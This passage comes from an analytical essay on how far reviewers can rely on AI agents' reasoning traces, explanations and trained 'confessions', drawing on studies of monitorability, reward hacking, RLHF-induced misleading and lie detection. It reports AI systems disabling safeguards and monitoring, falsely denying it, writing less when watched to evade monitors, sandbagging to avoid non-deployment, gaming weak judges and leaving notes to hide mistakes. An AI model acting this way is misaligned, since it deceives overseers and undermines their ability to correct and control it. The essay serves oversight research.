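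Even a detector this accurate would give a reviewer many false alarms when misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved misconduct, it would flag 99 of those 100 and about 376 of the 9,900 innocent runs, so roughly four in five flagged runs would be innocent. METR's setting was also artificial. The prompts told the models to use the clues, and the innocent runs came from easier problems than the guilty ones. METR says the results do not show how far anyone can rely on traces in real use.

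The argument is also limited to acts that the model cannot carry out without writing out its reasoning, and each new model may be able to do more without writing it out.

### The evidence from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that limit can move quickly. When OpenAI prevented the model from writing a trace, it could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks a model can handle without a trace may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version that writes no trace, but Astra often writes only a very short trace by default.

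OpenAI had a second model read Astra's traces and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. At most lengths, Astra's traces were less useful for this than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they were shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and often lacked the evidence the second model needed. In three of the test environments, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. This is what we would expect from METR's argument, since a model that has to write a lot still reveals a lot. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide working steps in innocent-looking text.

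Trace length did not explain everything. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer traces gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Earlier experiments with hints found the same pattern in much older models. In some shorter traces, Astra described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not regard the milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reader could easily overlook it.

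An agent can also change what it records when it knows someone will read it. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace made it write disproportionately less, and it sometimes escaped detection as a result. Unlike an official who writes more because they expect a lawsuit, an agent that expects a reader may have reason to write less.

Other developers' newest models offer some evidence that this is a trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though Argon's traces remain legible. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly better than an earlier version at controlling what appears in its trace when prompted to. A model would probably need this ability to conceal anything, though having it is not evidence of concealment.

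Traces can still contain what a reviewer wants. In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra discussed which targets were within its assignment in every run of a selected group, and often attacked targets outside it anyway. The coding agent that dropped a safeguard in October also ran on Astra. Deciding that a routine instruction permits a change takes one short step of reasoning, so METR's argument gives little assurance that an agent will write that step down. Even so, OpenAI was able to report that the agent had considered keeping the safeguard, presumably because its trace showed this.

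### Missing, compressed and unreadable traces

If the trace is empty, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent had no need to write or avoided writing. She has only the agent's later explanation and whatever other records exist. Officials who left a bare file might still remember what they had thought, but an agent that wrote nothing may have no comparable memory to question. Empty traces would also weaken monitoring that relies on them. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 if the system had been running.

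Compression is harder to notice. Developers often release a summary in place of the raw trace, and Li and colleagues warn that summarizing can remove hesitation and self-correction and add coherence that the trace lacked. For example, an agent might write that nobody mentioned the monitor, that it may be off limits, and that changing it is probably fine. The summary might read only that the agent confirmed the change was within scope, omitting the doubt that would matter most in judging the agent. Meeting the duty therefore requires the raw trace. Developers have good reasons not to publish it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it may contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, as developers did when they shared raw traces with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

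Some traces drift away from ordinary language. In a report on agents that had disabled its misalignment monitoring, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from their traces. These interpretations are useful, but someone other than the agent wrote them after the event, so they are second-hand ex-post explanations. Davies and Bearman want developers to score the legibility of traces from 0 to 4, using a model grader checked against human ratings.

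A legible trace may still be too difficult for its reader. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's trace and verdict on whether the code was secure, and the correct answer. The jury graded the analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, it agreed with human experts 42 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have agreed with them 53 percent of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a text would make it overflow the memory set aside for it. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

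Outsiders currently have few ways to track any of this. Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures, covering access to traces, their legibility and faithfulness, how much misconduct a monitor misses, and how much the traces help the monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of these, but none has published all five, and most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline but still released the model.

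An operator could try to prevent gaps in the record by blocking an agent from changing a safeguard until it has written down its reasons. This would guarantee some text, but METR's argument applies to writing that a model needs to do the task, and an agent that has already decided on the change needs to write only enough to satisfy the rule. Training that rewards or penalizes what appears in the trace could make the text a less accurate account of the decision.

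## When explanations are rewarded for convincing the reviewer

Developers train a model to write explanations the same way they train it to write anything else, by scoring its output and making high-scoring text more likely. If an explanation scores well whenever the reviewer accepts it, the model learns to write what reviewers accept. Reviewers often accept true explanations more readily than false ones, but they make mistakes, and the model can score higher by exploiting those mistakes.

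### Selecting for the reviewer's mistakes

Suppose a reviewer gives each explanation a score S, the sum of its merit M and an error E:

S = M + E.

The reviewer means to judge an explanation's merit, mainly whether it is accurate and complete. Her score also includes error, which is the effect of everything else that influences her, such as confident wording or a detail she has no time to check. If these errors average zero, she will not on average overrate an explanation picked at random.

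But an agent that can try out many explanations has reason to submit the one that scores highest. Suppose all the candidates have equal merit and the reviewer's errors are independent and normally distributed. The top-scoring candidate is then the one the reviewer overrates most, on average by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

Suppose every explanation deserves 50 points out of 100, the reviewer's scoring error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and she accepts anything she scores above 70. She would reject about 98 percent of explanations drawn at random. If the agent submits the highest-scoring of 100 explanations, she will reject it only about 10 percent of the time, although it is no better than the other 99. In the earlier deterrence example, the penalty worked only if the chance of rejection was above 20 percent, so choosing from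 100 drafts would be enough to defeat it.

Merit normally varies too, so selection also favors better explanations. If merit and error vary equally, the highest-rated of ten candidates has about 1.1 standard deviations of extra merit and the same amount of error. If error varies twice as much as merit, the highest-rated candidate has only about 0.7 standard deviations of extra merit, and its error is about 2.8 times the standard deviation of merit. Choosing the explanation a careless reviewer finds most convincing therefore still improves quality a little, but far less than the reviewer will think.

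The calculation is too optimistic when the agent has done something forbidden. It assumes that merit and error are independent, so an honest explanation is as likely as any other to please the reviewer. In practice, she should object to an honest account of a forbidden act. If the agent's reward depends on her accepting the account, the explanations that score well will mostly be false or incomplete.

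Training repeats this selection many times. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model's first draft may be as convincing as one picked from a large number of drafts, without the agent needing to compare drafts or intend to persuade anyone.

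Training on a reviewer's scores mostly teaches an agent to exploit the errors the reviewer makes consistently, such as overrating explanations that use technical vocabulary. A tired reviewer may also approve a weak explanation once, but random errors like that tend to cancel out over many episodes. Scoring each explanation several times and averaging the results removes random errors but not consistent ones.

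### What models learn from approval

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model was rewarded for convincing a weaker judge that its solutions to math problems were correct. The researchers used problems with checkable answers. They trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution reached the right answer, and the share of favorable votes became the reward. The reward kept rising during training, but the share of correct answers peaked at about 73 percent and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to whether the solutions were correct. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the scorer intended.

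Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure what was happening. A developer training an agent to explain its actions would usually have no such answers and would see only the rising reward.

A judge can miss even simple errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a small model working on a word problem about three people's drawings. The model correctly found that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A larger judge model accepted the answer. Confident wrong answers can also get past developers' monitoring for reward hacking. In a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said its training monitor reliably caught about 90 percent of the reward hacks it was tested on. In one of the hacks it missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

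In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an influential early experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers written before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and then scores the model being trained. For questions about a long passage, the evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right and could read the model's argument. For programming problems, they had ten minutes and could run the code.

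Training raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers by 14.3 percentage points on programming and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly more correct. With one reward model, the share of wrong reading answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. In programming, it wrote faulty code that still passed the simple tests the evaluators thought of.

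Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, found bugs in the original experiment, including inputs that were cut short. These bugs prevented the model from learning to be right, so it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive. The re-examination covered only one of the two versions of the reading experiment. With a newer model and a slightly more realistic setup, the reward hacking disappeared. With the bugs also fixed, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. The re-examination did not include a rerun of the programming experiment, but about 35 percent of that experiment's prompts had also been cut short. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique,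 reports that Wen still considers the original setup realistic.

The flawed experiment is still informative about a model that cannot earn approval honestly. An agent that must justify a forbidden act is in much the same position as a model that must answer questions about a passage it has only partly seen. A truthful answer is unlikely to win approval, so training for approval can only teach either one to argue better.

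Another follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a milder problem. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, an increase of 48 percent. In a set of marketplace tasks, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering is a particular concern for a reviewer of agents. An agent that reports "all tests passed" after deleting the one that failed has said nothing false, so a reviewer who checks each sentence separately will find no error.

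### Grading traces by accident

Developers have some reason to leave reasoning traces out of this process. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that penalizing a model for stating bad intentions in its trace can teach it to stop stating them. Because this is hard to detect, the paper suggests that developers may have to accept some loss of performance and avoid putting strong training pressure on traces. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to avoid such pressure, and in 2026 both disclosed that they had failed.

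Anthropic reported that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, and a few science and engineering tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it made Mythos Preview better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it.

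Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview had mixed results. When researchers replaced its trace with a paraphrase, it did just as well on math problems, so it was apparently not hiding a code in the wording. In another test, the model had to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this while writing long traces, but Mythos Preview did about 3.8 percent of the time. Anthropic does not attribute the increase to the error, and it might have happened anyway because the model is more capable.

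*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, for instance by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has only about a 0.02 percent chance (0.92^100) of containing none of them. Reading 100 examples would almost certainly have missed an earlier error, which affected fewer than one in 10,000.

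OpenAI found its error after building a system to detect this kind of grading and running it on past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that scored OpenAI's training episodes could read the traces in some of them, including 1.5 percent of those for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the scores, and that monitors could still learn about as much from the traces as before. It also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same result.

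Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. To explain its remaining concern, it imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and a grader that marks down only those. That would be 15 episodes in every million, too few to show up in the average scores. But there is so much training in total that the model might still learn to omit such remarks, while its traces stayed just as informative about everything else. Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3 percent that the error suppressed evidence of this kind.

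A reviewer who reads traces to find out why an agent acted would struggle to notice such a change, because ordinary cases would look the same and only the rare admission would be missing.

Redwood also doubts that accidents are the main way training affects traces. Rewarding a model's visible answers can change its traces too, because the model does not sharply separate the two kinds of writing. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits acquired from an earlier mistake. Even if a company never looks at traces during training, grading the explanations its agents give to reviewers could therefore make the traces read more like those explanations.

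### How people respond to false explanations

Training for approval would be less worrying if people were good at recognizing false explanations. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 participants and 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Participants rated how true each headline was on a scale from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label marking the headline as true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Some of the labels and explanations were deliberately wrong.

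Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. People's initial beliefs may account for part of this difference. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation can't raise that belief much, but a deceptive one can lower it a lot. The researchers had not specified this comparison in advance either, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

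The main result compares wrong labels with and without an explanation, which bears more directly on whether to ask for explanations at all. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. On average, people relied more on the wrong advice when it came with an explanation, even though the explanation gave them more text in which to find a mistake.

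People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support its conclusion than when it did. For true headlines, the researchers found no clear difference.

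These participants were members of the public judging headlines with no record to consult. A professional reviewer with access to an agent's logs should do better. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and nobody had trained it to convince these readers. An agent explaining its own work would write much better than GPT-3, and the reviewer probably would not have witnessed the events it described.

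*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models trained specifically to persuade. It finds that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts a listener's beliefs substantially increases misaligned behavior, including fabrication. The reward favors whatever persuades people most, whether or not the method is acceptable. Some of the fabrications were deception and others were hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces without any apparent aim. A reviewer can't easily tell the two apart by reading the text, and the reward is the same for both.

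One partial remedy is for a reviewer to look at what an agent did and write down her own view of it before opening the explanation. This would also protect her from presuming that there must have been a good reason. Danry and colleagues cite an experiment on food choices that used a similar approach. Limiting people's access to an AI system's advice, so that they had to think for themselves, made them less likely to over-rely on it, though they found this more demanding.

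### Rewards that do less damage

None of this means that any reward for explanations will make them worse. The danger comes largely from combining two rewards. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing its task and penalizes it when its trace reveals cheating, the best-paid behavior is cheating that the trace does not reveal. A developer who rewards a trace only for being easy to follow, whatever it says, creates no such conflict, because a clear description of misconduct earns as much as a clear description of honest work. (Rewarding a model purely for honesty about what it did is a separate idea.)

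Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the agent's actions. After early versions of Mythos Preview exceeded their permissions and used destructive workarounds during internal work, the company added training tasks that penalized this behavior. Those tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so that the model would gain nothing by doing the same thing more covertly. The approach seems sound, but the model also learns from many other tasks that do reward results, and a grader meant to assess clarity may still give higher marks to a trace that sounds reassuring.

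Another approach is to reward a critic for attacking the explanation. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their math experiment, which read each solution and argued to the judge that it was wrong. If the solver's reward was r, the critic received 1 − r, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other. The same model played both solver and critic. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without the critic, and the solver's accuracy no longer declined after its peak.

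Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training against the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic provided about 45 percent of the improvement that correct answers did (2.1 of 4.7 points). The steadiness matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Weakening the judge further normally led to faster reward hacking, but the researchers could compensate by letting the solver reply to the critic.

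But the critic also earns its reward by convincing the judge. In early trials with no length limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was too easily impressed by long arguments. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which sometimes kept it from making a good point properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts it. If an agent were accused of misconduct, such a critic would lead the reviewer to reject honest explanations along with dishonest ones.

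Math is also unusually easy to critique. A critic can point to the line where 5, 8 and 28 were added to get 31, and the judge can check the sum. If an agent says that it disabled an alert because it thought the instructions allowed it to, the explanation may contain no error that can be checked this way. The critic could ask why the agent left similar alerts alone or why it did not mention the change at the time, but the judge would need logs and messages to assess the answers. An AI judge may also be too charitable to other agents, whatever the critic says.

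An explanation can also be persuasive because it is true, so honesty and persuasiveness do not have to conflict, at least when the speaker has a good case. The repaired version of Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that training for approval can make answers more accurate when the model is able to find the right ones. In the persuasion research, models became both better behaved and more persuasive when they had explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of the methods used. This worked even for smaller models.

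Rewarding an agent for a convincing explanation may do little harm when the agent acted properly, because the truth supports its case. But if it acted badly, an honest explanation will make its conduct look worse. To avoid teaching the agent to lie, whoever sets the reward has to score the explanation separately from the act, so that an accurate account of a forbidden act scores higher than a persuasive defense of it.

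## Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

OpenAI has tried scoring a model's account of its work separately from the work itself. The company's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession states whether the model followed its instructions, so it is mainly a self-report, though it can include some explanation.

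### How a confession works

The model first answers the user as usual. The operator then sends a system message asking for a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones, and analyzes whether the answer satisfied each one. The report ends with any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

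During training, a separate judge model scores only the report, checking whether it lists all the objectives, analyzes them accurately and includes the uncertainties. If the model cheated and truthfully admits it, the report scores well, and the admission doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used separate examples to train the main answers and the reports. In about a quarter of cases, the model did a task and then learned only from the score on its report.

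In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where callers can report their own misconduct, collect the reward for the tip and keep whatever the misconduct earned them.

The agent that falsely denied dropping a safeguard in October 2026 was answering a user's direct question. A confession would have required it to list its objectives first, which should have included preserving the safeguard. If it had thought its instructions permitted the change, it should have reported that under judgment calls. But an agent that never regarded the safeguard as an objective could sincerely report that it had complied with everything.

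### Why honesty might pay

The judge of the report also makes mistakes, so a model might learn to exploit them, as models do when rewarded for persuasive answers. Barak and colleagues argue that this is less likely because the odds are different.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. If passing earns a reward of 1, a genuine attempt is worth 0.1 on average and the trick is worth 0.5, so training favors the trick. The model must then report on what it did. Suppose that a false report also has a 50 percent chance of fooling its judge, and let v be the chance that the judge verifies an honest one. Honesty earns more if

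v > 0.5.

This condition does not depend on how hard the original task was. For example, a model that could not have written the program can still point to the line where it rigged the test.

Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because an honest report is easy to write and check. A model that cheated deliberately can supply the evidence, and the judge only has to confirm the fault the model describes instead of searching the whole answer for others. More flagrant misconduct should be easier to prove.

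Rewarding admissions works best for misconduct that is visible in the answer. A judge can confirm that a test is missing, but it is harder to confirm that an agent deleted it because it misread an instruction. The method also requires honest reports to succeed more often than false ones, and either rate can change. If a more capable model could fool the judge with 90 percent of its false reports, more than 90 percent of its honest reports would have to succeed.

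### Training against a poor judge

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote about tennis and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In OpenAI's translation of the letter, one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words.

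As training continued, the model learned to exploit the judge, which became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. The confessions improved over the same period, even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end, when the model broke the word-count rule, it admitted this nearly 100 percent of the time. In its report on the chef's letter, it said it had tried to alternate the lengths and had even labeled the sentences, but had not met the requirement.

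This is the best evidence for the theory, because the model exploited the judge in one output and told the truth about it in the other. But a wrong word count is unusually easy to admit and verify. The judge that missed the error in a long letter could confirm it once the report pointed to the sentence.

### Results on unfamiliar tests

OpenAI also tested the trained model on tasks unlike those used in training, which OpenAI had designed to provoke misbehavior such as hallucination, reward hacking and scheming. Averaged across these tests, the probability that the model disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. Read literally, this is a share of all runs, not of the runs in which the model misbehaved. The share of misbehavior left unconfessed would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved in half of the runs, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

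Barak and colleagues later compared how confessions changed with a somewhat improved version of the training. A judge model received a definition of the bad behavior each test was meant to provoke and sorted the confessions into five categories. In the best category, the confessing model named an objective and said it had failed to meet that objective because of the bad behavior. In the other four, it mentioned the behavior without calling it a failure, said it was unsure, left the behavior out, or denied it.

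Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model usually said so or did not mention it. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to admit a failure outright and less likely to say it was unsure. The results varied considerably between tests, and the model got worse on one of them.

That test concerned sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they are more serious for a requirement to give reasons, because the model disclosed what it did but not why.

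### Whether the tests give a model any reason to lie

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has worked on competing methods, doubts that confession training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it. The tests encouraged the model to misbehave in its main answer, but it is unclear whether they gave it any reason to lie about this afterwards. OpenAI's analysis of the trained model's failures found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. If the untrained model was not lying either, training could not have made it lie less. Marks guesses that training instead made the model more thorough, which is still useful.

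Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu, two of the researchers behind the method, conceded much of this. They had not chosen the tests to induce dishonest confessions, and they found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's failures either. They denied that the model had merely learned its judge's preferences, because the judge in the tests received different instructions from the one in training. Marks accepted this point. Wu thought the improvement might be mostly in thoroughness but did not rule out greater honesty.

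OpenAI did not train a comparison model without confessions for the word-count experiment, and Wu, Barak and Marks disagree about how accurately such a model would confess. Wu expected it to be less accurate than the model trained to confess, and Barak thought its accuracy would stay flat. Marks suspected that its accuracy would improve anyway, because in his experience models that learn to cheat on tests do not become more likely to hide it when someone asks. Running the comparison would do much to show how much the confession training contributed.

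Thorough reports are valuable to a reviewer even if the model was never inclined to lie. But the reviewer of a powerful agent worries mostly about agents that have something to hide, and some evidence suggests that models hide things without being instructed to. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training for later instances of itself. Roughly 2 percent of the notes included instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

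### Training models that do lie

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, put a model under direct pressure to lie. They first trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about high-school-level questions. The model answered wrongly in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking every flight with American Airlines despite far higher prices, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

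Training the model to admit small factual errors also made it admit something much more serious, that it had a secret objective. It never admitted this before the training and almost always did afterwards, and it almost never claimed to have a secret objective when it had none. After the training, asking it a fixed series of four questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before.

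After the training, the model pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before and evaded a monitor just as often. It also admitted to what it was instructed to do whether or not it had succeeded, so a reviewer would still need other evidence of what had happened.

Confessing in these tests also meant disobeying an instruction to keep quiet. After training, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. This decline is a drawback for operators who rely on an agent to follow rules. Li and colleagues think the decline probably contributed to the confessions without being their main cause.

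When they trained the model only on the admissions and not on producing the wrong answers, most of the benefit disappeared, and questioning recovered no details of the secret objectives. This supports Marks's view that honesty training has to happen where the model would otherwise be dishonest.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that Marks took part in, used five settings to test several models that lie for different reasons. Two settings used the public Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave wrong answers when a user seemed to intend harm or when its instructions gave it a role that encouraged lying. The other three used models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. One obeyed encrypted instructions and denied knowing about them, one did badly at math unless the prompt contained a password, and one had a hidden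 tendency to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. Among other things, that last model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong and made up explanations for doing so.

The researchers trained these models on unrelated examples of honesty. In one example, an assistant for drivers, instructed to play down dangerous faults, tells a user that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the user asks whether this advice was honest, the assistant admits that it was not. Training on such examples raised the average rate of honest answers across the five settings from 27 to 52 percent. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised the rate to 65 percent.

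The team also tried something closer to confessions. They trained the model to tell the truth in an "honest-only" mode marked by its own tags, hoping it would keep its knowledge in this mode but not its tendency to lie. This worked no better than training the ordinary assistant to be honest. Models sometimes still lied in the mode, even when the researchers tried to separate it more sharply from the ordinary assistant by giving it a distinctive style or by training the assistant to lie in the same situations.

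This result weakens the case for confessions as a protected channel, but does not refute it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a more capable model, whereas Anthropic had its models imitate written examples. Wang and colleagues still consider the idea promising. Honesty training inside the special mode also made the assistant more honest outside it, so the imperfect separation had a benefit.

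Confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a stricter separation, with the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that stay switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore cannot alter the main model's behavior.

Average honesty rates also hide large differences between settings. Anthropic's best combination of training and prompting reached about 80 percent or more in three settings, but did much worse with the model that had a hidden tendency. With honesty training, that model revealed its tendency 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent with prompting alone. Reviewers most need an agent's account of its own motives, which was the hardest thing to obtain in these tests. The researchers are not certain that the model knew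 of its tendency in the way it knew facts.

*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie often do not clearly believe the opposite of what they say, which makes many results on lie detection hard to interpret. Instead of training models to lie, a team including Marks and Neel Nanda (2026) studied Chinese open models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models, for example, frequently make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have learned the facts.

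In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag their own covert misbehavior as it happens. For GPT-4.1, the training reduced the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 percent.

### False confessions

A model can also admit to things it did not do. In tests for *Did you lie?*, Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. It did this on 31 of 160 relevant questions, while one Qwen model did so on one question and another on four.

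False confessions would waste a reviewer's time and could lead an operator to repair something that was working, so a developer has to reward accuracy rather than admission. OpenAI's judge is supposed to mark down false admissions as well as false denials, but if admissions are easier to verify, the judge may still teach the model to admit too much. Wu has noted that the trained model made false confessions slightly more often on some tests.

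### What the reviewer asks for

The wording of a question can determine how much a model reveals. Li and colleagues got the best results by starting with a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a secret objective, then gradually allowing it to answer more freely. When they dropped that question and asked more openly what the objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Questions about whether it had caused harm worked least well, partly because some objectives, such as buying expensive flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful.

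Anthropic's researchers also found that models were better at identifying their own lies when they assessed the conversation as a quoted transcript than when the user asked afterwards whether the last answer had been a lie. A reviewer can therefore ask an agent the same question in more than one way and investigate if the answers disagree.

Better wording does not help when the reviewer has not thought to ask about a subject. Barak and colleagues accept that a model may confess honestly in response to questions people ask it, but not to "questions we did not know to ask". The list of objectives reduces this problem, because the model has to work out for itself what it should have done. But the report covers only what is on the list, and researchers at Anthropic observe that a model can conceal a great deal without making a false statement. For example, an agent might change a supplier's bank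 details while tidying a database. If nothing on its list concerns payments, it can describe the tidying accurately and never mention the change.

A model writes a reasoning trace for its own use while working, so the trace may contain something that no reviewer would have thought to ask about. A confession is more orderly, and a judge grades it for honesty, but it mainly covers whether the model broke its instructions and includes less about how that happened. Barak and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

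They tested this by giving a monitor the trace, the confession or both. A monitor with the confession often did worse than one with the trace, although confessions improved the results on some tests. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions, which are meant to report wrongdoing, because some of the tests measured whether a monitor could tell that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. But a duty to give reasons is partly a duty to say what influenced a decision. This evidence suggests that a reviewer who wants to know what influenced an agent would do better to start with its trace, if there is one.

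Confessions may become more useful as traces become less so. GPT-6 Astra's traces reveal less than its predecessor's, and OpenAI found that the model is better able to control what they contain. OpenAI also found that confessions still worked when a model had written no trace at all. Barak and colleagues think a model's access to activations from its earlier work may also help it report reasoning it never wrote down, but they have not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's.

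### Amnesty and deterrence

Confession training deliberately sets the penalty for a truthful admission to zero. This encourages a model to confess honestly, but it also prevents the confession from deterring misconduct. In the deterrence model described earlier, deterrence comes from the expected penalty for a forbidden act, q × S, where S is the penalty for a bad explanation. OpenAI says that confessions bring bad behavior to light but do not prevent it.

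If a developer tries to use both rewards, we can estimate the effect by adding them up. This is a simplification, because OpenAI trained the two outputs on separate examples. In the earlier programming task, the model has a 10 percent chance of solving it and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. We also assume that the judge accepts 80 percent of honest reports and 50 percent of false ones. The table gives the model's average total reward under three invented schemes.

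| What the model does | No penalties | Admitting to cheating costs 0.5 | Admitting costs 0.5, a detected denial costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports truthfully | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cheats and denies it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

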